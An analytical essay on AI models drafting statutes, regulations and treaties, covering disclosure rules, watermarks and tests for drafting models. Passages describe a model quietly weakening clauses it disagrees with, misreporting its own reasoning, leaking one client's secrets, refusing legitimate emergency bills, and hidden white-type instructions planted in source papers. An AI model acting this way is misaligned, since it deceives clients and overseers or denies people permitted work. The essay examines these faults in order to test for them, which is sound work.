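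For the strike bill, finding out how much notice other countries require is gathering knowledge, while deciding how far patients' safety should limit a nurse's right to strike is a judgment. A clause that requires 28 days' notice depends on both, so a model that writes it has made that judgment while apparently doing clerical work. The distinction is therefore more useful as advice to drafters than as a way to divide drafting into safe and unsafe tasks. Drafters can have the model set out what seven, 14 and 28 days would each mean for hospitals and unions and then let the minister choose, although the minister will still be choosing from a list that the model made.

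Zamboni also argues that legislation creates the future, while AI's knowledge depends on the past. This argument is less convincing, because human lawyers learn from old laws too, but it is a fair reason to take extra care with new problems, where the model has few old laws to draw on.

### Treaties

States interpret treaties under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, interpreters start in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also take account of what the parties later agreed and did. A word has a special meaning only if the parties intended one.

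A treaty binds a state because the state consented to its text, regardless of who or what drafted it. Japan can't escape a fishing treaty by showing that Chile used a language model to write the article on fees.

Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets interpreters consult the preparatory record to confirm their reading, or to settle the meaning when the words are ambiguous or obscure, or lead to an absurd result. If a Chilean diplomat drafts a clause with a language model, the chat log is part of the history of the text, but the other delegations never saw it. A tribunal would probably give it little weight, because it shows at most what Chile wanted. If a chair circulated the model's instructions with the draft, they would carry more weight, because the delegations had read them when they agreed to the text.

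A model's own explanation of a word shouldn't count as evidence of what the parties meant, because the delegates may never have had that reason in mind. It becomes evidence if all the parties accept it in an agreed commentary.

The negotiating record could also become thinner. Lawyers still cite what delegates said in the Security Council in 1967 when they argue about Resolution 242. If a model talks to each delegation privately and proposes a compromise that they all accept the same afternoon, there may be no speeches or bracketed drafts to consult, and the private talks would probably stay secret.

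Under Article 33, each authentic language version of a treaty has equal authority unless the parties agreed that one prevails, and interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in all of them. If Articles 31 and 32 don't remove a difference in meaning, interpreters adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions. So if a model translates an English draft into Arabic and the delegations authenticate both, a translation error in the Arabic is part of the treaty, with the same status as the English sentence. The states can correct it later if they agree that it is an error, but a state that benefits from it may not agree.

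### American regulations and the duty to give reasons

An American agency must give reasons for a regulation as well as adopt it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it must publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and a court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges look at whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem, answered the significant comments and explained how the evidence led to its choice. They consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time, even if its lawyers later think of better ones.

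Machine authorship alone probably wouldn't invalidate a rule. Staff have always written preambles for the officials who sign them, and judges are reluctant to investigate what an official was thinking. But they do sometimes reject a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let the government add a citizenship question to the census on the basis of an explanation that seemed contrived. If an agency settles on a policy and only then has a model produce the reasons, the dates on the prompts could become evidence that those reasons were a pretext.

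In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an essay for the Harvard Journal on Legislation, Ascher (2026) considers how an agency could properly review a model's work, leaving legal doctrine aside. He compares the model to a junior employee whose work a manager has to check, and argues that agencies shouldn't use it where checking the answer would take as long as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant decision would mean doing the research again.

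Public comments raise the same difficulty. A proposed rule can attract thousands of them, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency overlooks a significant one. Ascher suggests running the model on comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with what the staff found at the time. That seems sensible, but it measures only how often the model misses something, and one missed comment can be enough for a lawsuit.

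Ascher also wants agencies to generate no more text than their staff can evaluate, and is extremely sceptical of the Transportation Department's plan for that reason. Reviewers can become complacent even when they have enough time. The essay quotes Bridget Dooling, a professor, as saying that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". An official who can't finish the paragraph on why a rule exempts small firms may realise that there is no good reason for the exemption, but may miss this if a model writes the paragraph.

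### The proposed California amendment

An official can comply with all these rules without telling anybody that a model wrote the text, but some have disclosed it voluntarily. In 2023 Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, introduced a bill to regulate AI models with a note saying that ChatGPT had helped to draft it and that any errors were the fault of its human authors. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) lists similar disclosures by lawmakers in Arizona, New York and Congress. Rabanos and Spaić cite Rosário's explanation that he kept quiet because the council wouldn't even have voted on his proposal if he had revealed where it came from.

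Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on 7 December 2026 that would forbid AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking and invalidate any law made that way. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and the amendment wouldn't ban AI drafting outright. Two-thirds of each house would have to approve the amendment before it went to the voters.

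Krell didn't explain how anyone would establish this. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a ban has to be precise about what people can't use and who can't use it. If "replaced" means no human decided to pass the law, the amendment would almost never apply, because legislators vote on every bill. If it means a model made a choice no human considered, the amendment could apply to most bills a model drafted. Kingsland's backflow fee would be a good test case, because the council adopted it but it isn't clear that anyone decided it should be annual.

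Invalidity is also a harsh penalty for a vague offence. Suppose California passes a food safety law, and three years later a company facing a fine argues that a model wrote the section on inspections. If the company wins, everyone else loses the law's protection too. The court would need the legislators' chat logs, and the legislators would probably claim privilege. Their staff would have a good reason not to keep logs, and challengers would use an honest note like Finegold's as their first evidence against the law. A milder rule could require disclosure before the vote and leave the law in force afterwards.

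Calo also worries that lawmakers who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, fears that they could stop thinking problems through for themselves. But he adds that people have biases and limitations of their own, and that AI might reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking.

Politicians can face criticism for disclosing that they used a language model. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings, and opposition politicians attacked him for relying on it. Coglianese summed up the public's reaction as "We elected a president, not an algorithm". Lee would have avoided the criticism if he had used Gemini without mentioning it.

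### The European Parliament

Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, favours openness about lawmakers' use of AI over a ban. On 4 November 2026 she told members of the Parliament (MEPs) that drafting an amendment with AI can't replace a real debate with colleagues, and that people should know when lawmakers have used AI so that voters can hold them to account. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Politico's report of the event.

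Officials at the European Parliament were worried about a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which cited laws that don't exist. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general, described an MEP who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove the advice wrong.

Since 2024, the European Parliament has required its staff to label work they do with AI, but MEPs don't have to say when a model helped with an amendment, a question or a speech. It is odd to require a label on a clerk's briefing note but not on an amendment that may become EU law. The administration is now preparing guidelines on openness, confidential files and checking. The Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to bind MEPs, as Kitson (2026) reports in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*.

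Eight days after Metsola spoke, MEPs backed a resolution on AI in the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. They said AI shouldn't replace human political responsibility, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

Comparable rules in other parliaments are hard to find. American agencies publish lists of the ways they use AI, and Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents and identify regulations to rescind. The public can learn from such a list that the tool exists, but not which regulations it drafted.

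### Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(4) of the AI Act imposes a broader duty. A person or organisation that uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose the use of AI. The duty, which also binds public authorities, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) explains that amendments postponed some of the Act's other obligations, but they did not change this date. The maximum fine is generally €15 million, or 3% of a company's turnover if that is higher, and €750,000 for an EU institution.

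However, disclosure is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, but they set a fairly high standard for review. Somebody with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting spelling doesn't count, and neither does review by another AI system. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

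It isn't clear whether Article 50(4) applies to laws. A published bill concerns a matter of public interest, but its purpose is arguably to bind people rather than to inform them. The Commission's examples of texts that need a label include an unreviewed storm warning and an unreviewed summary of an article about a town council's decision, but no statute, regulation or treaty. The article much more clearly covers an explanatory memorandum, which exists to inform people. It doesn't cover drafts that stay inside a ministry, because the Commission doesn't treat an organisation's internal texts as published. The same should be true of papers that circulate only among a small group of delegations.

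Even if the duty covers laws, most would qualify for the exception. When government lawyers have checked a bill and a minister has introduced it, the bill has had human review and somebody is responsible for it. The risk is greater after politicians agree on an EU law, when specialist lawyers revise the wording so that all the language versions match. If they used a model for this and nobody checked its substantive changes, the exception would no longer apply.

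The exception makes sense for newspapers, whose readers mainly want to know whether somebody checked the facts. It works less well for laws, because a reviewer can confirm every fact behind the strike clause without discovering that a model chose the 28 days. The label would also appear mainly on texts that nobody had properly reviewed, which few governments would want to publish.

### Five levels of disclosure

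A government could disclose anything from one line on a cover page to the complete history of a text. For the strike clause, readers would learn quite different things at each level of disclosure.

| Level | What a reader would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A model helped with the bill | People stop noticing it |
| Statement of the model's role | A model proposed the 28 days and an official accepted them | Officials can list only the choices they noticed |
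| Model and version | Which model proposed the 28 days | Means little to most readers |
| Retained prompts and drafts | The official's request called strikes "reckless" | Exposes legal advice and fallback positions if published |
| Marked-up text | Which words the model wrote | Confuses writing a word with making a choice |

A label disclosing that a text was drafted with a model is easy to add, and it reveals neither legal advice nor a negotiating position. But it becomes less informative as models become more common. Suppose that 4% of bills drafted with a model contain a serious error, compared with 2% of other bills. If one bill in ten carries the label, seeing it should raise a reader's estimate of the risk from 2.2% to 4%. If nine in ten carry it, the estimate rises only from 3.8% to 4%. Similarly, the warnings about cancer-causing chemicals that California has required since the 1980s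 are so common in places like hotels and car parks that many people walk past without reading them.

A statement of the model's role gives people information they can act on. If officials write in the explanatory notes that a model proposed the notice period, the union knows which number to question. The statement can be two sentences long and needn't reveal what the ministry's lawyers advised. Officials can only disclose the model's choices that they notice, though, and they will miss some. The statement could also become a label again if every ministry writes that "AI supported the drafting process under human oversight". A rule requiring the statement to name specific clauses would make that harder.

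Recording the model and version takes little effort and could be useful years later. If researchers find that one version consistently lengthened notice periods, governments can use the record to look up which laws were drafted with it. In a negotiation, publishing the record too early would be unwise, because the other side could put its own proposals to the same model and see what advice it produces.

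Prompts and drafts are the best evidence of how a clause came about, but they are also the hardest to publish. A government lawyer's prompts may contain legal advice, which most legal systems protect so that officials can speak frankly to their lawyers. A delegation's prompts may contain the terms it would settle for. Prompts written by Kingsland's city manager eventually appeared in a newspaper after a reporter's records request. If officials expected theirs to appear within a month, some would switch to private accounts.

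But a government can keep these records without publishing them straight away. Ascher recommends that the lawyers and policymakers who review a model's output see the prompts that produced it. This poses little risk to confidentiality, because the reviewers work for the same agency, and it would have shown the health ministry's lawyer the word "reckless". An independent auditor could check a sample, and archives could open the rest after a fixed period, as they do with other government papers. Even then, the logs may omit the supplier's standing instructions, and a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time.

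A marked-up text has the same limit as a detector, even though it looks like the most exact form of disclosure. If a lawyer changes the model's "28 days" to "four weeks", the markup will show a human author even though the period is the same. Negotiators would also object, because delegations sometimes accept a phrase on the grounds that it comes from the chair and no longer belongs to their opponents. Markup showing that the phrase started in a rival delegation's model could undo the compromise.

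For most bills and regulations, it is probably best to publish a statement of the model's role and keep the version and prompts on file. Treaties need a different arrangement, such as letting each delegation keep its own logs private while the conference publishes a statement about any tool the parties shared. Japan and Chile, for example, both need to know who instructed the model that wrote the chair's text, but neither needs to know how the other wrote its proposals.

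### Why editing weakens a watermark

These forms of disclosure all depend on officials keeping honest records. A watermark depends less on the official because the model's developer builds it in. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. According to the Commission's guidelines, developers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

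John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a well-known method for watermarking text in 2023. Before the model writes each word, software uses the previous word and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into two halves, green and red. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. The reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can count the green words. About 50% of the words in human text are green, while watermarked text might have 70%, for example.

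In a 400-word section of a bill, the model would then write about 280 green words, whereas a person would write about 200. For human text, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is:

√(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10 words

The model's text is eight standard deviations above the human average, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

Editing does more damage than one might expect. A word that a person substitutes is green only half the time. It also changes how the software sorts the vocabulary for the next word, so that word's colour becomes random too. The watermark survives only where a word and the one before it are both untouched:

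green share = 0.5 + 0.2 × share of words where both survive

If an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random, both words in a pair remain in 56% of cases (0.75 × 0.75). The section then has about 245 green words, which is 4.5 standard deviations above average and still good evidence. If the editor replaces half the words, both remain in 25% of cases and the count falls to 220. That is two standard deviations above average, a level human text would reach by chance in about one section in 44. In a 100-word clause, replacing half the words would leave the count only one standard deviation above average, which is hardly evidence.

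Watermarks also work poorly in legal text. After "This Act may be cited", the next word is nearly always "as", whether or not the watermark favours it, so standard phrases carry very little of the pattern. An official could remove most of what remains by having a model without a watermark reword or translate the text. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may be able to switch the watermark off.

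## What properties a drafting model needs

Before relying on a drafting model, an office should work out how a draft can go wrong and test the model for each fault. Some faults have already turned up. Kingsland's city manager got a draft with an annual fee he hadn't asked for, and Claude Haiku cited invented article numbers in its reasons for Romanian bills. Other faults are just as easy to describe, but nobody seems to have looked for them yet.

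### A fishing clause and its open choices

Suppose Chile's fisheries ministry gives a model this instruction:

> Draft an article that lets Japanese boats take up to 10% of our jack mackerel catch each year, for $100 a tonne. An independent body should settle disputes. Either country can leave if it gives notice.

The model might write:

> 1. In each calendar year, Japanese vessels may take in Chilean waters a quantity of jack mackerel not exceeding 10% of Chile's total catch in 2024.
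> 2. Japan shall pay Chile 100 United States dollars for each tonne landed.
> 3. If consultations do not settle a dispute within 90 days, either Party may submit it to arbitration.
> 4. Either Party may terminate this Agreement by giving 12 months' written notice.

This is clear and follows the instruction, but the ministry didn't choose 2024, arbitration or 12 months. The model should return a list of such choices with the draft:

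| Open choice | In the draft | Alternatives | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota base year | 2024 | The current year, or a five-year average | Who loses if the stock shrinks |
| Dispute forum | Arbitration | The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | Cost, and who picks the judges |
| Exit notice | 12 months | Six months, or three years | How soon Chile can end the fishing, and whether boat owners will invest |
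| Basis of the fee | Fish landed, paid by Japan | Fish caught, paid by boat owners | Fish thrown back, and unpaid bills |

The base year could matter most. If Chile caught 600,000 tonnes in 2024, Japanese boats can take 60,000 tonnes every year. If the stock then shrinks and Chile's catch falls to 300,000 tonnes, the Japanese limit is still 60,000 tonnes, now 20% of Chile's catch. A limit based on the current year would fall to 30,000 tonnes.

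With a list like this, the model also doesn't have to stop and ask about every word. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that a model that can't tell what a user wants should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI also warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step may start confirming everything automatically, much as Kingsland's city manager kept answering "yes". The list should therefore be short and start with the choices that most affect what somebody pays, receives or may do.

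To test this, an office could take detailed instructions from past agreements, delete ten details and see whether the model lists the choices this leaves open. If it lists 20 choices, including eight of the ten, it has found 80% of those the office created. Someone then has to read the other 12, which may be clutter or choices the office itself had overlooked.

The office can also have the model draft the article 20 times. If the base year varies between drafts, the instruction didn't specify it, whether or not the model listed it. Repeated drafting won't reveal a choice that the model makes the same way every time, such as a 12-month notice period in all 20 drafts.

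Nobody seems to have published either test on legal instructions. In the experiment with recipes, models often translated for an unnamed "neighbour" without asking which language to use, which suggests that some would do badly.

### Fidelity to instructions

A draft is faithful if it does everything the client asked for and nothing else. A lawyer who hasn't seen the instructions is the best person to test this. The lawyer reads the draft and lists what each side must, may and may not do, and the official who gave the instructions then marks every difference from them.

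No published study appears to have done this for a statute or treaty, but a study with a different purpose hints at what one might find. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, a method for testing models against any written set of rules, turned passages from eleven policy documents into short rules. An expert compared 56 of these rules with the original passages and judged 94.6% faithful, but noticed that the rules tended to lose their qualifiers. That would be a serious fault in a law. For example, "Japanese boats may not enter the reserve except in an emergency" becomes much harsher without the exception.

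A drafting model should query apparent mistakes in the client's instructions rather than copy them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who forgets a "not", and wants the model to check before doing anything with serious consequences. If a ministry's note says that boats may use explosives, the model should ask whether a "not" is missing before it drafts the licence.

### Citations and source documents

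A citation is accurate if the law exists, is in force and supports the sentence that relies on it. Software can check the first two conditions against a legal database, but a person has to check the third, so it helps if the model gives a probability that each citation is accurate. If it gives 200 citations a probability of 90%, about 180 should be accurate.

Researchers have tested accuracy more than this kind of self-knowledge. In 2024, a Stanford team found that commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Those tools are old now, but the complaints in the European Parliament about invented laws are from this autumn. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026. The rule is sensible, but it isn't evidence that models follow it.

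Source documents can also contain instructions to the model. An industry group could submit a paper on jack mackerel with an instruction in white type for any AI system to recommend a 2024 base year. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found similar instructions in 17 research papers, which contained hidden requests for favourable reviews aimed at reviewers who used AI. Agencies that invite public comments on their rules are particularly exposed because they accept documents from anyone.

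OpenAI gives quoted text and retrieved documents no authority over its models. In one of its examples, a list of productivity tips ends with a request to search the user's email and forward the results to a stranger. The model should summarise the tips and mention the odd request, but not act on it. In a drafting test, the office should compare clauses written with and without a hidden instruction in the source text, because the model might report the instruction and still be influenced by it. Researchers regularly test models against hidden instructions, but mostly ones that would steal data or misuse a tool, and a forwarded email is much easier to notice than a slightly different base year in a draft.

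### Names, vague wording and secrets

A model treats parties equally if the terms it drafts stay the same when only the parties' names or the working language change. Offices can use the paired test to check the effect of names. To check the effect of language, they can give the model the same brief in Spanish and Japanese and compare the fees and deadlines in the two drafts. Models' answers about the war in Ukraine varied with the language of the question, but no one seems to have run either test on a treaty article.

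Preserving constructive ambiguity is harder, because the model may not recognize that the wording is deliberate. Suppose Chile and Japan can't agree on whether their deal covers squid, so they settle on "jack mackerel and associated species". A model asked to tidy the text might define "associated species" and reopen the dispute. It should leave the phrase alone and ask whether the parties want it vague.

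An office could test this by having the model edit texts that contain both deliberate and accidental ambiguities. If all the ambiguities were deliberate, a model could pass by changing nothing. The office should run the test again with a note identifying the phrases to protect, because a model that fails without the note may be usable with it. Models also don't appear to have been tested this way.

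A drafting model needs to keep its clients' positions separate, so that nothing Chile tells it in confidence affects its work for Japan. A model doesn't normally carry information from one customer's conversation to another's unless the product stores it or the supplier trains on it. But a model used by a mediator is given both sides' papers by design.

A drafting model that works for more than one party can leak a secret without stating it. Suppose the model is told in 200 test runs that Chile would accept $80 a tonne, and in another 200 that Chile would accept $95. If it advises Japan to offer less in the first set, it has leaked Chile's secret, even if the advice never mentions it. When Chile and Japan are separate clients, any difference in the advice beyond chance is a failure. When the model is helping a mediator, its proposals may have to reflect what each side will accept, so the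 parties should agree beforehand how it may use their limits. There seems to be no published test of this kind on negotiating drafts.

### Objecting openly

A model's training may incline it against what its client wants. If a ministry asks for a $1 million fine for illegal fishing, the model could write the clause and attach an objection, or openly refuse. It should never add "where appropriate" to make the fine easier to avoid and then present the clause as its best work.

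*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's approach as warning people about a mistake but letting them make it. The model also shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If it expects the minister to regret the fine, it should say so and leave the figure unchanged. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude may decline all or part of a task, but if it helps, it should either do its best or make clear where it hasn't.

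An office could test for quiet weakening by asking the model for 100 clauses that tighten fishing rules and 100 that loosen them. Nobody seems to have tried this. Suppose lawyers find unintended loopholes in 15% of the strict clauses and unintended restrictions in 5% of the lenient ones, and the model objected to none of them. Strict clauses may be harder to write, so the office should compare the model's errors with a human drafter's before suspecting the model. The office also has a reason not to rely on the model's own account, because some Claude models said they were ignoring a donation and then revised their estimates until they triggered it.

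### Loyalty and impartiality

A ministry's lawyer, unlike a mediator, is supposed to take sides, so the two should use the same list of open choices for the fishing clause differently. Chile's drafter would recommend a limit based on the current year's catch, which protects Chile if the stock shrinks, and perhaps a short exit notice. A mediator would put the alternatives in square brackets and explain the disadvantages of each for both countries.

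A drafting model has to identify the role it has been given. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's models should approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what they seem to want to hear. This would help a conference chair, whose drafting tool should stay neutral even when the request makes the chair's opinions obvious.

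A model that drafts neutrally by default can put a ministry at a disadvantage. If an official forgets to say that the model is working for Chile, it may write an even-handed clause, and Chile would be making concessions before the talks start. Neutrality is still probably the better default, since a ministry can strengthen a neutral draft before sending it, while a mediator caught favouring one side may not be trusted again.

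In both roles, the model shouldn't mislead readers about what a draft does. A loyal drafter can keep Chile's minimum price secret and argue for Chile's preferred forum. But if the draft sends every dispute to Chilean courts, the model shouldn't write an explanatory note that calls this a technical change. In domestic drafting, it should likewise refuse if a minister asks it to hide a new power in the definitions so that parliament won't notice it.

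Constructive ambiguity makes this limit harder to apply, because it also involves wording whose effect is unclear. But in constructive ambiguity the parties know that they read the wording differently, as the delegates did with "territories" in 1967. If Chile inserts a phrase with a second meaning that Japan hasn't noticed, Chile has deceived Japan. Some human negotiators would do it anyway, and a ministry might complain that a model that refuses puts it at a disadvantage. But a model that would deceive Japan on Chile's instructions could also deceive Chile when working for Japan.

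The other limit is on helping someone take or keep power unlawfully, for example by drafting a decree that postpones an election without legal authority. This limit is harder to apply when the draft would itself change the law. A parliament can lawfully give a government emergency powers, and after an earthquake it may need to do so within hours. A model that refused all such bills could not help then. A better model could reasonably draft the powers, point out any missing safeguards, such as an expiry date or court review, and refuse only if the purpose is clearly to escape elections or the courts.

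Even this lets a private, often foreign, company influence what a parliament can easily draft, though human drafters can still write anything the model won't. That objection is strongest for ordinary policy and weakest for something like a coup, so the company should limit firm refusals to extreme cases.

### What the developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long descriptions of how their models should behave. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The practical differences for a drafting office are smaller than this contrast suggests.

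Both companies want their models to be neutral by default. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people with opposing beliefs and usually keeps personal opinions private. It lets businesses that build products on Claude adjust this default, as a supplier to a ministry would need to.

OpenAI ranks instructions strictly, with its own fixed rules first, then instructions sent by OpenAI, then those from the product's developer, and then the user's. Anthropic also gives itself, developers and users different levels of trust, but it leaves Claude more room for judgment and has it treat instructions inside documents as information rather than orders. A ministry that wants predictable behaviour might prefer OpenAI's ranking. But OpenAI's 2025 edition also says that developers may not know about messages that OpenAI inserts, so a conference that published every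 instruction it gave to a shared tool might still not know all the instructions the tool received.

Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about honesty towards the other side. It wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, which is close to the role of Chile's drafter. OpenAI's honesty principle, as Newsroom America summarises it, is that the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. That supports the list of open choices, but it is less clear how Chile's model should treat Japan.

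Anthropic absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether anyone is hiding something. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI whose control or benefits are "concentrated in the hands of a few". OpenAI's red lines, which Mowshowitz says the October edition left unchanged, rule out using its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. The power hidden in the definitions is an awkward case for both companies because it is deceptive but far less extreme than a coup.

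Parliament also should not expect a model to warn it, because both companies have told their models not to report users to outsiders on their own initiative. If a model refuses to hide the clause, the minister can try a different model.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. Those cases matter because models handle them differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used scenarios that forced models to trade one value against another, and found systematic disagreements between them. The scenarios with the most disagreement also pointed to problems in OpenAI's rules. An office that has tested how one company's model balances loyalty against fairness can't assume that another company's model will balance them the same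 way.

### How far models comply

OpenAI's models follow its rules fairly well, according to the company's own figures. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested them on 596 short conversations. In one, the developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the improvement may have come from changes to the rules. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, so its score may be biased.

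Rhodes and Singer got worse results when they tested only mandatory rules, those with words such as "must", and included prompts that pressured the model to break them. GPT-5.5 broke 31.7% of OpenAI's mandatory rules and GPT-4o broke 41.5%. Two Claude models broke 22.0% and 23.2% of the same rules, although OpenAI wrote them for its own models. One of the Claude models failed none of 88 tests of the mandatory rules in Anthropic's constitution, and the other failed three of 87.

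Anthropic's lead is partly due to its document, since every model, including those from other companies, scored higher on the constitution than on OpenAI's rules. Dropping qualifiers from the rules also inflated the number of violations, because a model could break a shortened rule while obeying the full one. The result depends on the judge as well. In a smaller sample, GPT-4o's failure rate on OpenAI's mandatory rules was 35% with the main judge, a Claude model, but 22.5% and 42.5% with two others.

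However, the three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. A drafting office could therefore write its own rules, such as "list every number the instructions didn't supply", and use this method to choose between models, but it shouldn't use the method to certify that a model follows 95% of the rules.

None of these results covers the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's rules, which the company says its models don't yet fully follow. None of them measures drafting either, so a model that does well on haikus could still do poorly at drafting quotas.

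### Relying on procedure

A sceptic could reasonably say that this attention to the model is misplaced, because governments have always relied on checks rather than on the character of their drafters. They have a second lawyer review the draft, let opponents attack it and, for many regulations, ask the public for comments. An office can see whether these steps took place, but it can't see where a model's loyalties lie.

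For the fishing clause, Chile could have one company's model write the draft and another's check it for mistakes, while a human drafter remains responsible for the text. Japan's lawyers would examine it for terms that hurt Japan, and both governments could show it to fishing communities before signing. These steps would catch many of the defects that a human drafter or even a badly biased model would introduce.

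The protection depends on the checkers making different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers has a 20% chance of missing a particular defect. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all three rely on the same model and always miss the same things, the chance is 20%. In between, suppose that the three behave like a single checker half the time and independently otherwise:

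0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104, or 10.4%

Three partly dependent checkers are better than one, but they miss the defect 13 times as often as three independent ones.

Lawyers on opposite sides have good reason to look for each other's tricks, but less reason to look for an option that neither side's model produced. If both models default to basing a quota on a single past year's catch, Chile may argue for 2022 and Japan for 2024, and nobody will suggest using the current year's catch. The two sides are also unlikely to object to a clause that suits them both but harms a third country fishing the same stock. Public comments might reveal these problems, but if most commenters also ask the same model what to write, a thousand comments could contain the same five points.

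Before anyone opens the model's draft, a lawyer can take the easy precaution of listing the questions that the clause must answer. The lawyer might still forget the base year, but not because the draft omitted it.

A small state with three drafters can't have one of them write out the questions for every bill, so it has to rely more on the model's own list of open choices than Britain or Japan would.
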